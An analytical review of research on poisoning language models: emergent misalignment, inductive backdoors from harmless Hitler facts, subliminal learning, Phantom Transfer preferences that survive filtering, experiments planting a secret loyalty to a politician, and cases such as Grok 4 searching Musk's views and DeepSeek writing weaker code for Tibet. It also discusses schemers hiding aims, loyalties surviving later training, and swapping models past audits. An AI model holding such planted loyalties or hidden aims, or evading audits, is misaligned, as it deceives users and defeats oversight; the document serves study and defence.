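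Emergent misalignment easily passes the test of generalisation, since the bad behaviour spreads far beyond its training data. It doesn't pass the test of varied means and a fixed end, because enslaving humanity, praising Nazis and giving one user bad advice don't seem to serve a common end. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". Kwon and colleagues similarly distinguish it from secret loyalties, observing that it has no specific principal. These models have acquired a character, but the eight questions can't show whether one of them would persist with a plan.

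### A persona built from harmless facts

The training data in those experiments was visibly bad to anyone who knew enough about security or medicine. Betley, Cocola and colleagues took the idea further in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). As Saxena describes their best-known experiment, they trained a model on harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, with formatting tags as the trigger, mixed with ordinary data that made up 97% of the total. The model became broadly misaligned when the tags were present and behaved normally otherwise.

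Each fact, such as the person's taste in music or the name of his dog, was unobjectionable and did not identify him on its own. Together the facts fit one man, about whom the model had already learned a great deal in pre-training. The fine-tuning in effect taught the model to be that man, and the views came from what it already knew. Lamerton and Roger describe inductive backdoors in general as ones that emerge when a model generalises over training examples that are individually benign. In the classical road-sign backdoor, by contrast, each poisoned example was labelled with the wrong answer that the attacker wanted the network to learn.

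The facts are more suspicious together than individually. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model filter on the Hitler dataset. Given a description of the attack, the filter flagged every poisoned example and wrongly flagged 0.07% of the rest. A developer would not have that description, but the result shows that the dataset contains enough information to detect the attack.

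Such a persona comes closer to a goal than a vaguely malicious character does, because the man it imitates had aims, and the model can state them. But the model can state those aims in character without pursuing them, just as an actor can explain a conspirator's plans without carrying them out. To learn whether the model also pursues them, one would have to give it tasks whose outcomes affect those aims and in which pursuing them takes several steps.

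### Preferences that travel through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, which they named subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats the basic design with two small open models and ten animals. The experimenter gives a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love pandas, and asks it to continue sequences of random numbers. The experimenter then filters the sequences and fine-tunes a "student" model on them. A control student learns from the numbers of a teacher without the trait. If the panda student names pandas as its favourite animal more often than the control does, something about pandas has passed through the numbers.

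It is not entirely clear what a student model acquires from its teacher. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that in earlier studies of preference, the teacher always favoured the target. Such studies can't distinguish a student that has acquired the teacher's liking for pandas from one in which the idea of a panda has simply become more prominent. The second kind of student would say "panda" when asked for its favourite animal, and perhaps also when asked which animal it would least like to meet. Loyalty experiments that count how often a model names its principal have the same ambiguity.

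Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. They found that instructing the teacher to love an animal has much the same effect as adding such a vector, and that the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning. If that is right, fine-tuning can give a model the equivalent of a short instruction that never appears in the data. At least for simple tastes, then, there may be little difference between telling a model to have a trait and training it to have one.

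Researchers still dispute the conditions for subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues found no transfer between two model families, Qwen and OLMo. A Qwen student trained by an OLMo teacher that favoured dogs named dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training. In the reverse direction, the rate barely rose, from 11.9% to 13.2%. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that teacher and student need not share initial weights, pre-training data or even architecture, although transfer may work in only one direction. That study used models that had only gone through pre-training, which may explain part of the difference. It also found the effect without LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. This conflicts with the title of the earlier *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*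 (2026).

*Beyond Owls* (2026) examines whether anything more complicated than a preference can pass this way. It reports that students acquired certain abilities and a backdoor from unrelated data. The backdoor passed through number sequences that contained neither the names nor the French involved in it. The study also examines whether a student can inherit a teacher's tendency to cheat on an agentic task, which is closer to goal-directed behaviour than a favourite animal is. However, the student did worse than its teacher in every experiment, and one of the abilities passed on to a significant degree only when the student saw the teacher's full probabilities for each token instead of the text alone.

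### Phantom Transfer

Random numbers are not realistic training data for an assistant, so Draganov and colleagues tested whether a similar effect could survive in an ordinary fine-tuning set that a developer had tried to clean. They instructed a teacher model to favour a target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The model then wrote short answers to a standard collection of 52,000 general instructions. The researchers removed every answer that referred to the target or showed any detectable warmth towards it, and the remaining answers looked like training data for a model that gives brief replies.

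They then fine-tuned other models on the data and asked each one, in 50 different wordings, to name its favourite thing of the relevant kind, such as its favourite country. Models trained on equivalent answers from a neutral teacher almost never named the target. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, which learned from data written by Google's Gemma 3. The first column of results is a baseline, for data from which the researchers had removed a tenth at random. The second is for data from which a filter model that had been told the target and the method removed whatever it flagged as suspicious. The third is for data in which another model had rewritten every answer.

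| Target | Random removal | Informed filter | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed filter failed because it found at most about 6% of the poisoned answers to remove. The preference also passed between unrelated families of models, from Gemma to GPT-4.1 here and to Llama and Qwen in further tests, though its strength was hard to predict. For Reagan it was 96% in a Qwen model and 6% in a newer Gemma model. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from filtering and rewriting marginal. That understates how useful rewriting would be to a developer. It didn't remove the preference, but it cut the figure for Stalin by three-quarters and, in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24%.

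The poison's effect depended on the share of examples poisoned rather than the number, whereas Souly and colleagues found that backdoors need a fixed number. A set of 5,000 examples with 2,000 poisoned worked as well as a set of 10,000 with 4,000 poisoned. A likely reason is that this poison has no rare trigger, so clean answers to everyday requests directly counteract the preference. If so, an attacker who wants a behaviour that is always present loses the advantage that a trigger gives against very large datasets.

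Draganov and colleagues also produced a conditional version, in which a liking for Catholicism appeared when the question mentioned Reagan. Questions that mentioned the United States also increased this liking, but less. The reverse, a liking for Reagan triggered by Catholicism, worked much worse.

The threat of secret loyalties motivated the research, but the main measure was a stated preference. The researchers also asked for the model's least favourite thing, because a model that merely tended to mention the United Kingdom would name it there too. Even a real preference does not amount to a goal. Many people would name Italy as their favourite country but have never done anything to advance its interests. Similarly, a model that prefers the United Kingdom would not necessarily slant a trade analysis in its favour, let alone judge when a slant would go unnoticed.

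### How hard is a loyalty to plant?

Alignment researchers disagree about how much further an attacker would have to go. Some expect planting a loyalty to be easy because prompting alone can produce the behaviour. A user can tell a capable model that it secretly serves a certain government and should act when it sees a code phrase, and the model needs no training to do so. It already knows what the government is, what it broadly wants and how a secret loyalist would behave. The same holds for thousands of less famous organisations, though not for a principal the model had read nothing about, such as a fictional trade union. The model has also seen many examples in pre-training of people who hide a bias, such as advertisers, propagandists and employees with a grudge. On this view, the attacker only has to connect a cue to a pattern the model has already learned. Since researchers have done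 this with a Hitler persona, they should be able to do it with a loyal assistant, which looks no more complicated.

The opposing side accepts the point about knowledge, but holds that it is difficult to get a model to actually pursue the principal's interests through poisoned data alone. If the data shows the model giving a principal's supporters more help than it gives others, the model may learn only that, and never infer that it should also weaken the code it writes for the principal's enemies. Speaking as a known historical figure after a cue is also different from reasoning about consequences over many steps on somebody's behalf. People who take this view concede that they don't know how much harder such reasoning is to instil, or whether a clever attack could overcome the difficulty.

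The experiments settle the question of knowledge in favour of those who expect planting a goal to be easy. No example in the insecure code praised Nazis, and no fact in the Hitler data stated his politics, yet both appeared in the finished models. Fine-tuning can draw on what a model already knows to produce much that the training data never demonstrated. Triggers can confine the result, as Saxena's figures and the Hitler experiment both show. The work on steering vectors gives this side some further support. If training can leave a model with the equivalent of an instruction, then what models do under instruction is some evidence of what they would do after such training. But that work concerned simple preferences, and Draganov and colleagues mostly failed to reproduce Phantom Transfer with steering vectors, so the account may not cover even all preferences.

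Lamerton and Roger's experiment bears most directly on the comparison. They fine-tuned a Qwen model at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to have a narrow loyalty to one politician. When a user showed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model was meant to encourage drastic and harmful action. Otherwise it was meant to behave as a normal assistant, including with supporters of other politicians. On 200 new conversations that met the condition, the three models showed the loyalty 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user lacked such views, and in at most 1% of conversations about someone else.

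For comparison, Lamerton and Roger used the same training method to plant the declaration of love for the politician in the 7-billion-parameter model. It worked every time once training reached 896 examples, while the loyalty reached only 70% even with the full training file of about 60,000 conversations. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour, and on its face the result supports the view that loyalty is harder to plant.

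The raw ratio of about 67 to 1 overstates the gap. At around 1,000 examples, the simple backdoor also went off in 21% of cases where it shouldn't have, and this rate fell to 1% only by 16,000 examples. The loyalty's false alarms were about that rare, so at similar false-alarm rates the gap is closer to four to one. The tasks also differed in more than complexity. The loyal model had to encourage violence, which its earlier safety training opposed, while the simple backdoor only had to produce a sentence of affection, which nothing opposed. A loyalty that required no harmful speech might have taken fewer examples, but nobody has separated the effect of complexity from that of safety training.

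The models also learned something narrower than loyalty in the usual sense. Their end stays fixed, and they distinguish their politician from others, but their means hardly vary, since they always respond to the same kind of user with the same kind of encouragement. When a separate automated system conducted the conversations, the models trained on more diluted data showed the behaviour in 0 to 3% of them, so the loyalty generalised poorly. Lamerton and Roger suggest that their training produced an especially narrow behaviour and that a well-funded attacker with better data could do more. As it stands, the behaviour is closer to a conditional habit than to the pursuit of a goal.

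A planted loyalty can also generalise too broadly. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of an attacker who wants loyalty to the leader of North Korea and gets a model that supports authoritarian governments everywhere, which would soon expose the loyalty. The essay nevertheless finds little evidence that this will hold attackers back, on the ground that the loyalties in Phantom Transfer and in Lamerton and Roger's work stayed within their intended bounds. That was true of Lamerton and Roger's main models, but another version, trained only on conversations in which the loyalty should appear, also encouraged extreme action for other politicians in 19 of 100 test conversations, mostly for figures politically similar to the intended one. The researchers put the true number nearer 13, since some of the 19 were probably errors by the judging model.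 Even so, the model seems to have learned a loyalty to a type of politician, the kind of failure the essay describes.

The same essay adds that a loyalty planted early would have to survive later training, perhaps through deceptive alignment, because developers continue to train their models. None of these experiments imposed that requirement. A model that met it would be treating the developer's training as an obstacle and finding a way round it, which is strong evidence of a goal. The experiments here measured answers to questions and encouragement in conversation. None tested whether the model would find another route when the planted behaviour's usual one was blocked, or whether it would adapt when the principal's wishes changed. The disagreement over strategic pursuit will therefore remain open until someone builds a loyalty with a broad action space and runs these tests, which is among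 the first projects that Kwon and colleagues propose.

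## Can a hidden trigger arise without an attacker?

Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the model then gave bad advice about a fishing trip, although nobody had chosen fishing as a trigger. Their training data was visibly bad, but a model can also pick up a hidden condition from data that nobody tampered with, and it may then behave much like a model with a backdoor.

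### Cows and grass

Suppose a developer trains an image classifier on photographs of farm animals. Most of the cows stand in fields, so a green background predicts "cow" almost as well as the animal's shape does, and may be easier to learn. Nothing in the loss function discourages the network from relying on the grass. The classifier does well on test photographs from the same source, which also show cows in fields, but fails on a cow on a beach. Anyone who noticed this could put grass behind another animal to get the answer "cow".

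In their final report on the US research programme TrojAI, Reese and colleagues call weaknesses that arise without an attacker "natural trojans". They write that these blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. The testers who studied them preferred the term "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies intent.

The competing teams in the programme built detectors to tell backdoored models from clean ones, and the detectors kept flagging some clean models. The testers wondered whether those models had weaknesses of their own, so they picked out the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the twelve rounds they examined, and in the other three there were only one or two. The suspect models had often gone through more adversarial training, which uses deliberately distorted inputs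 to make a network harder to fool. In one round, half of them were trained on the same one of eleven datasets. But the patterns changed from round to round, and the detectors may have performed poorly on unfamiliar models. The testers didn't establish that any of these models had a natural vulnerability.

A second experiment looked for the vulnerabilities directly in traffic-sign classifiers. For each network, clean or backdoored, the testers used optimisation to design a patch that would make it misread signs in a consistent way. Clean and backdoored networks were about equally easy to fool, except that some patches worked unusually well on the backdoored ones. In many of these cases, the optimisation had recovered the planted trigger. Apart from those, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. A plain black patch or random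 noise usually did much worse than a designed patch. The testers concluded that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, though the natural weaknesses could still be serious.

That conclusion holds for the patches they tried. But a patch that someone has to design for a particular network is closer to an adversarial example than to the grass behind a cow. The third experiment came closer to the grass. The testers imagined a classifier that has learned to associate football pitches with schools, so that an army could disguise a base by building a pitch on it. To search for such associations, they took a network trained on more than a million satellite images of about 60 kinds of facility, and compared its error rates on the same kind of facility under different conditions:

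$$z = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the error rates under the two conditions, $n$ and $n'$ are the numbers of images, and $p^*$ is the error rate for both groups together. The further $z$ is from zero, the harder it is to attribute the difference to chance. For military facilities, $z$ was −15.5 when the testers compared images from longitudes between about 30 and 60 degrees east with images from elsewhere. It was −14.3 for images taken between eight and nine in the morning.

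These differences are too large to be due to chance, even though the testers searched many possible bands and hours and reported the most extreme. But $z$ also grows with the number of images, so it doesn't show how much the error rate changed. Bases in one region may also look different from bases in another, and an army can't move a base to a different longitude to confuse a classifier. The testers didn't test the football pitch, and they left for later whether models with higher scores set off more false alarms.

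The programme offers less evidence about language models. Reese and colleagues suggest that a model could learn harmful responses to certain wordings from biased or misleading text, but they note that very few studies have looked. Their experiment used models that researchers had deliberately poisoned, one based on Llama 2 and two on Gemma 2. Attention scores measure how heavily a model draws on each earlier token, and the poisoned models gave high scores to their trigger words. For Gemma, the comparison covered five prompts per trigger. They present this as a first step towards studying natural trojans in language models, but they didn't examine a language model that had acquired one. The best evidence on whether language models acquire natural trojans comes from models already in use.

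### Telling an attack from an accident

When a model in use misbehaves on some subject, outsiders usually see the behaviour and have to guess at the cause. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that someone planted it and $N$ the hypothesis that it arose from ordinary training. By Bayes' theorem, a piece of evidence $E$ changes the odds between them like this:

$$\frac{\Pr(A \mid E)}{\Pr(N \mid E)} = \frac{\Pr(E \mid A)}{\Pr(E \mid N)} \cdot \frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(N)}$$

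Evidence therefore helps only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Knowing who benefits often doesn't help. For example, a chatbot that favours its owner benefits the owner whether or not anyone arranged it. A precise trigger can be much stronger evidence. A string of random characters that triggers one particular command almost never arises by accident, because ordinary text doesn't connect the two. A trigger topic such as religion or a country is weak evidence either way, because models learn many associations with topics, and a careful attacker might choose a topic for exactly that reason.

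The training data could come close to settling whether someone planted a hidden trigger. Finding stickered stop signs labelled as speed limits, like those Gu and colleagues used, would be nearly enough evidence on its own. Finding nothing would prove less, since Draganov and colleagues passed on preferences through answers that looked innocent. Training records show who added which data, who changed the scoring and who could write to the weights. They could also show that the company itself wanted the behaviour, which would make it neither an intrusion nor an accident. These records are usually the best evidence, but companies rarely let outsiders see them.

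### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's views before it answered a controversial question. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and told it to answer in one word. Its displayed reasoning included a search of Musk's posts on X, and it answered "Israel".

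The behaviour wasn't consistent. For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked which side "one" should support, it ran general searches and produced a long answer with a table of arguments.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, was an obvious possible cause. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which contained an instruction to consult sources representing all parties but none to consult Musk. Willison guessed that Grok sometimes inferred that Musk's opinion was relevant to its own because xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. He thought there was a good chance this was unintended.

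xAI soon gave much the same explanation. When a user asks what Grok thinks, the company said, the model reasons that an AI has no opinion, but that it is Grok 4 by xAI, and it then searches for what xAI or Musk has said "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction that answers must come from the model's own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

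This account explains why "you" and "one" led to different answers, which a planted loyalty to Musk would not obviously do. It would also be odd for an attacker to plant a loyalty that shows in the model's visible searches. The fact that Musk benefits is weak evidence of a planted loyalty, since a model that inferred it should defer to its owner would favour him too. An outsider who controls the system prompt could test the account further by telling the model that another company had built it. If the model then looked up that company's owner, the habit would be general and not specific to Musk.

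Even a clear result wouldn't show why the model acquired the habit. Its training might have rewarded agreement with Musk, whether or not anyone intended it, and only xAI has the records that could show this. The new instruction doesn't settle the question either, because a system prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

An incident two months earlier shows that a company's records can establish when a prompt was changed and whether the change went through review. In May 2025, xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's automatic reply account on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing the normal review. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* notes that xAI did not disclose who was responsible. The company promised to publish its system prompts so that outsiders could check them.

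By July, that check was incomplete. xAI blamed a run of antisemitic posts partly on a line in the system prompt about not being afraid to offend people, but the technology writer John Gruber (2025) pointed out that the line did not appear in the published history. A prompt is a page or so of text and far easier to publish than training records, yet outsiders still couldn't rely on having all of it.

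### Less secure code for Tibet

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and made its weights public. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, tested whether irrelevant political details changed the quality of the code the model wrote. CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt, some of which said that the code was for a particular kind of organisation, or for one in a particular place. It sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model scored the answers for security flaws. On 85 answers that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

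DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without such details, and 27.2% of the time when the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but by these figures it is about 43%, or about eight more vulnerable answers in every hundred.

That one comparison is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 30 comparisons, and the study's design allowed 120. The wider pattern is more persuasive. References to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the country's north-west, also made the code significantly less secure, and both are subjects one would have expected in advance to be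 sensitive for the Chinese government.

A follow-up request for a more complicated web application included several of these references. The model built an application that worked but did not check who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page. In 35% of attempts, the application also stored passwords insecurely. A similar request for a football fan club's site produced less severe flaws.

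The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, but its reply was a one-sentence refusal. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must have come from training.

The testers said they lacked the information to determine why the code got worse, but offered one possible explanation. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. The model could then have learned to associate certain groups with bad things, and this association could have affected its code, much as narrow training had broad effects in Betley and colleagues' work on emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained the model specifically to write insecure code.

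The details mostly support that view. CrowdStrike's published example was a payment page for a financial institution in Tibet. The code contained secret values in plain text and was not valid in the requested language, whereas a spy would want code that runs. The refusals look like the intended result of political training, and the bad code looks like a side effect. However, Reese and colleagues point out that a planted behaviour doesn't have to be reliable if many people will use the model. The Chinese government would benefit from weak software in Tibet whether or not the behaviour was planted, so that benefit doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

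Outsiders can test this model much more thoroughly than Grok, because they have the weights. The list of prompts included organisations run by the Islamic State. If the model writes bad code for groups it associates with bad things, its code for the Islamic State should be worse too. If it sabotages the Chinese government's opponents, that code should be unaffected. CrowdStrike reports effects by name only for Tibet, Falun Gong and the Uyghurs. Researchers could also fine-tune an ordinary open model on politically compliant answers and see whether its code got worse.

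The weights don't include the training data or the records of how DeepSeek used it. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. The Chinese government may therefore be able to get that evidence, but it is also the party such an attack would have served.

### The Pravda network

Investigators of the Pravda network found a likely cause first and then looked for its effect on chatbots, whereas the Grok and DeepSeek investigations started from odd behaviour and looked for its cause. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes how one team built a language model, the French government agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024 as a coordinated system of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda in several languages, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. DFRLab's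 *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) linked it to an IT company in Crimea.

The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, proposed that the network is aimed at AI systems and called the tactic "LLM grooming". In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the group says it had found the sites so hostile to human readers that their main purpose seemed to be automated distribution. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since the sites might also be hard to read because they were built cheaply or meant for search engines.

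There is better evidence of intent for a different Russian operation because its plans leaked, which investigators can rarely count on. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* relays Bloomberg's reporting on the leak, which came from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. The plans included reference websites built specifically for collection into AI training data.

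Outsiders can partly check whether the network's pages reached any training data, because many developers draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, describes assembling a list of 306 domains linked to the network and searching the archive for them. DFRLab's audit, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), found the network's content in the archive, along with material from the Russian broadcaster RT and an operation close to the Chinese government. With some prompting, a major open-weights model could reproduce such content almost word for word.

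This shows that propaganda of this kind was in the model's training data, but not which site it came from. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network mostly copies other people's material, including Russian state media. The model could therefore have learned the same words from the originals. A model can also reproduce a text without treating it as true.

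Several groups have measured what chatbots tell their users. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the first widely cited figure in March 2025. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, then tested four chatbots from two countries with 13 prompts, collecting 416 answers. The German broadcaster NDR ran its own small check, described in Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. GDI (2026), in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, deliberately chose subjects that the mainstream press had barely covered. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers about the 2026 Latvian election from four AI search assistants.

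| Check | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Answers repeating the network's false claims | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Answers supporting a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Answers citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| NDR, in Centrum.cz | Queries for which chatbots cited the network | 2 of 30 |
| GDI | Answers repeating contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites | about 70% |
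| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Answers citing hostile-state sources, by language of question | 34.6% Russian, 9.8% English, 4.0% Latvian |

Much of the difference in results comes from which questions each group asked and which answers it counted. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, 34 answers cited a Pravda site, but only four used the link to support a false claim. Almost all 34 were responses to very specific questions that closely matched the site's stories. They attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and found little evidence of grooming.

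They assumed that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of question. That seems too strong, because a propagandist may do best on topics nobody else is writing about, and may create such a topic by inventing a story. A backdoor with a rare trigger likewise has little other text to compete with. DFRLab cites Souly and colleagues as showing that 250 documents can compromise a model's answers, but their finding doesn't transfer directly to propaganda, because an opinion about the war in Ukraine, for example, would have to compete with an enormous amount of other text.

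The larger problem is that nearly all these figures describe chatbots that search the web as they answer. When one of them cites a Pravda page, it has found the page through search, and its weights may contain nothing from Pravda. Citing pages found this way is a weakness in the product, but it isn't data poisoning. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences between languages mainly to how the assistants retrieve their sources, and found no rise in exposure before the election.

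A tester could separate the two by asking the same questions with the search function switched off, which anyone can do with an open model. Learning whether the network caused a wrong answer requires comparing two models that differ only in whether their training data contained the network's pages. The developers of TildeOpen removed the network's domains from their data, so they were in a position to run this comparison. Outside researchers could also run it with small models, since Common Crawl is public and Souly and colleagues have already trained 72 models for a similar purpose. The comparison would show what the pages can do to a model of that size. Whether they affected a commercial chatbot depends on which pages passed the company's filters, which only the company knows.

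## Is a poisoned model compromised or misaligned?

A model may behave the same way whether its hidden trigger came from an attacker or from an accident of training. "Compromised" describes a model's history and "misaligned" describes its dispositions, so a model can be both or only one. A chatbot that learned to flatter its users is misaligned but not compromised. If an attacker poisons a model's training data and later training removes the effect, the model is compromised but not misaligned.

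People still argue over whether to call a poisoned model compromised or misaligned because they want the label to settle other questions, such as who is to blame, which team should repair the model, and whether the case is evidence about the dangers of AI itself.

### Cause, state and remedy

Classifying by cause means asking whether someone without authority altered the model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) take roughly this approach in *AI Integrity*. They define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's behaviour, and they apply this to the weights, the training data and the computers that process that data. An investigator using this approach looks mainly at records of who changed what.

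One of their examples shows that authority needs a careful definition. In 2025, they report, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get past the model's safety guardrails. The researcher did not break into any system and presumably had the right to publish the text. Users who press "thumbs up" on bad answers in the hope that the company will train on their ratings are in a similar position. These people have the authority to publish or to rate, but they lack the authority that matters here, which is the authority to decide how the model behaves.

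Classifying a model by its state means asking what it is disposed to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misalignment this way. Under its definition, a model's behaviour is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. A reason is intrinsic if it lies in the model or its training, so that the model could in principle have predicted it. The model need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, could detect it. If a model tells a joke about death to someone who, unknown to it, is at a funeral, the reason for the harm lies outside the model, and the paper calls that a mistake.

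The intrinsic reasons they list include incorrect training data, so a backdoored model meets their definition whenever the trigger leads to harm, even though none of their five example scenarios involves an attacker.

Classifying by remedy means asking what would fix the problem and who is responsible for fixing it. The table applies all three approaches to a simple backdoor and to a secret loyalty.

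| Classify by | Fixed-output backdoor from an outsider | Secret loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Compromised | Compromised, unless whoever planted it had the authority |
| State | One unwanted act under one condition | Readiness to serve the principal by whatever means the model chooses |
| Remedy | Close the entry point and restore or retrain the model | The same, plus audits for hidden aims and limits on what the model may do |

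Knowing how a model got its backdoor tells us more than knowing that it is misaligned. An agent that runs an attacker's command when it reads an odd string is misaligned by Shah and colleagues' definition, but the word suggests more than that. Their diagram sums up misalignment as "The AI is an adversary". When a network misreads a sign with a sticker on it, the adversary is the contractor who trained the network, not the network itself.

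Banerjee and Aarne say that the main difference between a basic backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty is the model's capability, and that the method of attack may be identical. They think poison that produces a crude bias in today's models could make a more capable model scheme on the attacker's behalf. If so, an investigator could know exactly who tampered with the data, and how, and still have little idea what the model would do next, which is the most important thing to know about a loyalty.

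Remedies don't divide neatly between security and alignment teams. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, lists three measures for an AI company, which are preventing anyone from swapping a widely used model for another, auditing the trained model for hidden aims, and keeping a tamper-proof record of all the training data. Security staff would prevent swaps and alignment researchers would do the audits, while the data record would help both. The note suggests that in January 2026 the leading companies were doing only the audits. If so, the easiest way to get a secretly loyal model into use would be to swap it in after the audit, and better audits would not help. Once a company had stopped swaps, an attacker would have to plant the loyalty in training, and the audits would matter a great deal. The model could be the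 same in both situations, so the remedy depends partly on the company's other defences. The choice of remedy is therefore useful for dividing up work but a poor guide to what is wrong with a model.

### Does a secret loyalty need a culprit?

Kwon and colleagues use the term "secret loyalty" to describe both a model's state and its cause, since their definition, as Forethought summarises it, requires the loyalty to be intentional. They therefore want AI developers to treat the integrity of the training pipeline as a security problem, with controls that also apply to executives.

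A schemer is an AI that hides its aims from the people overseeing it. An online essay, *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, classifies schemers' motives separately by origin (inserted or accidental) and content (loyalty to a principal or something else). An employee can insert a loyalty to himself by tampering with training data, and an extremist can insert an ideology. A badly designed reward might accidentally make a model loyal to the chief executive, and reinforcement learning might accidentally give it a drive to preserve itself. According to the essay, though, the most likely combinations are inserted loyalties and accidental motives of other kinds.

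Models can show something like loyalty to one person even if nobody planted it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models from different laboratories in a business setting where the model reported to a chief executive. The model could read a document showing that the executive's bonus depended on reaching a profit target, and the researchers varied whether the company was on course to reach it. The models acted to benefit the executive personally without being told to, and the company's closeness to its target did not explain this. This bias is weaker than the loyalties that worry Kwon and colleagues, since it arises from a reporting relationship and would presumably attach to whoever held the job.

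A definition of secret loyalty that includes intent can be hard to apply. An auditor who finds that a model favours the chief executive can't say whether it has a secret loyalty until someone discovers how the bias arose, which may never happen. We can't yet say, for example, whether Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions show a secret loyalty.

Kwon and colleagues think defenders' main advantage is that a loyalty has a specific principal to look for, and this advantage doesn't depend on intent either. Kwon adds in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that the list of people and organizations someone might plausibly make a model loyal to is long but finite, so auditors can work through it. The same list would include a chief executive to whom a model became loyal by accident.

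Intent affects how hard a loyalty is to detect and prevent. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that an attacker can learn how the auditors work and keep adjusting the model until it passes, which an accident of training can't do. But an attacker also has to get something into the pipeline, which gives the defender a chance to block it and may leave traces. The essay mentions an exercise in which auditors identified a model's hidden goal after finding the training data that had put it there. The risk of losing a career or going to prison may also deter attackers. These are good reasons to investigate the cause of a loyalty, but the definition doesn't have to include that cause.

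### Where two risk schemes put poisoning

Developers and governments sort AI risks into broad categories, which might settle where a poisoned model belongs. Shah and colleagues use four: misuse, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people and systems. They separate misuse from misalignment by who has the bad intent, because stopping a malicious person takes different measures from stopping a malicious AI. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes.

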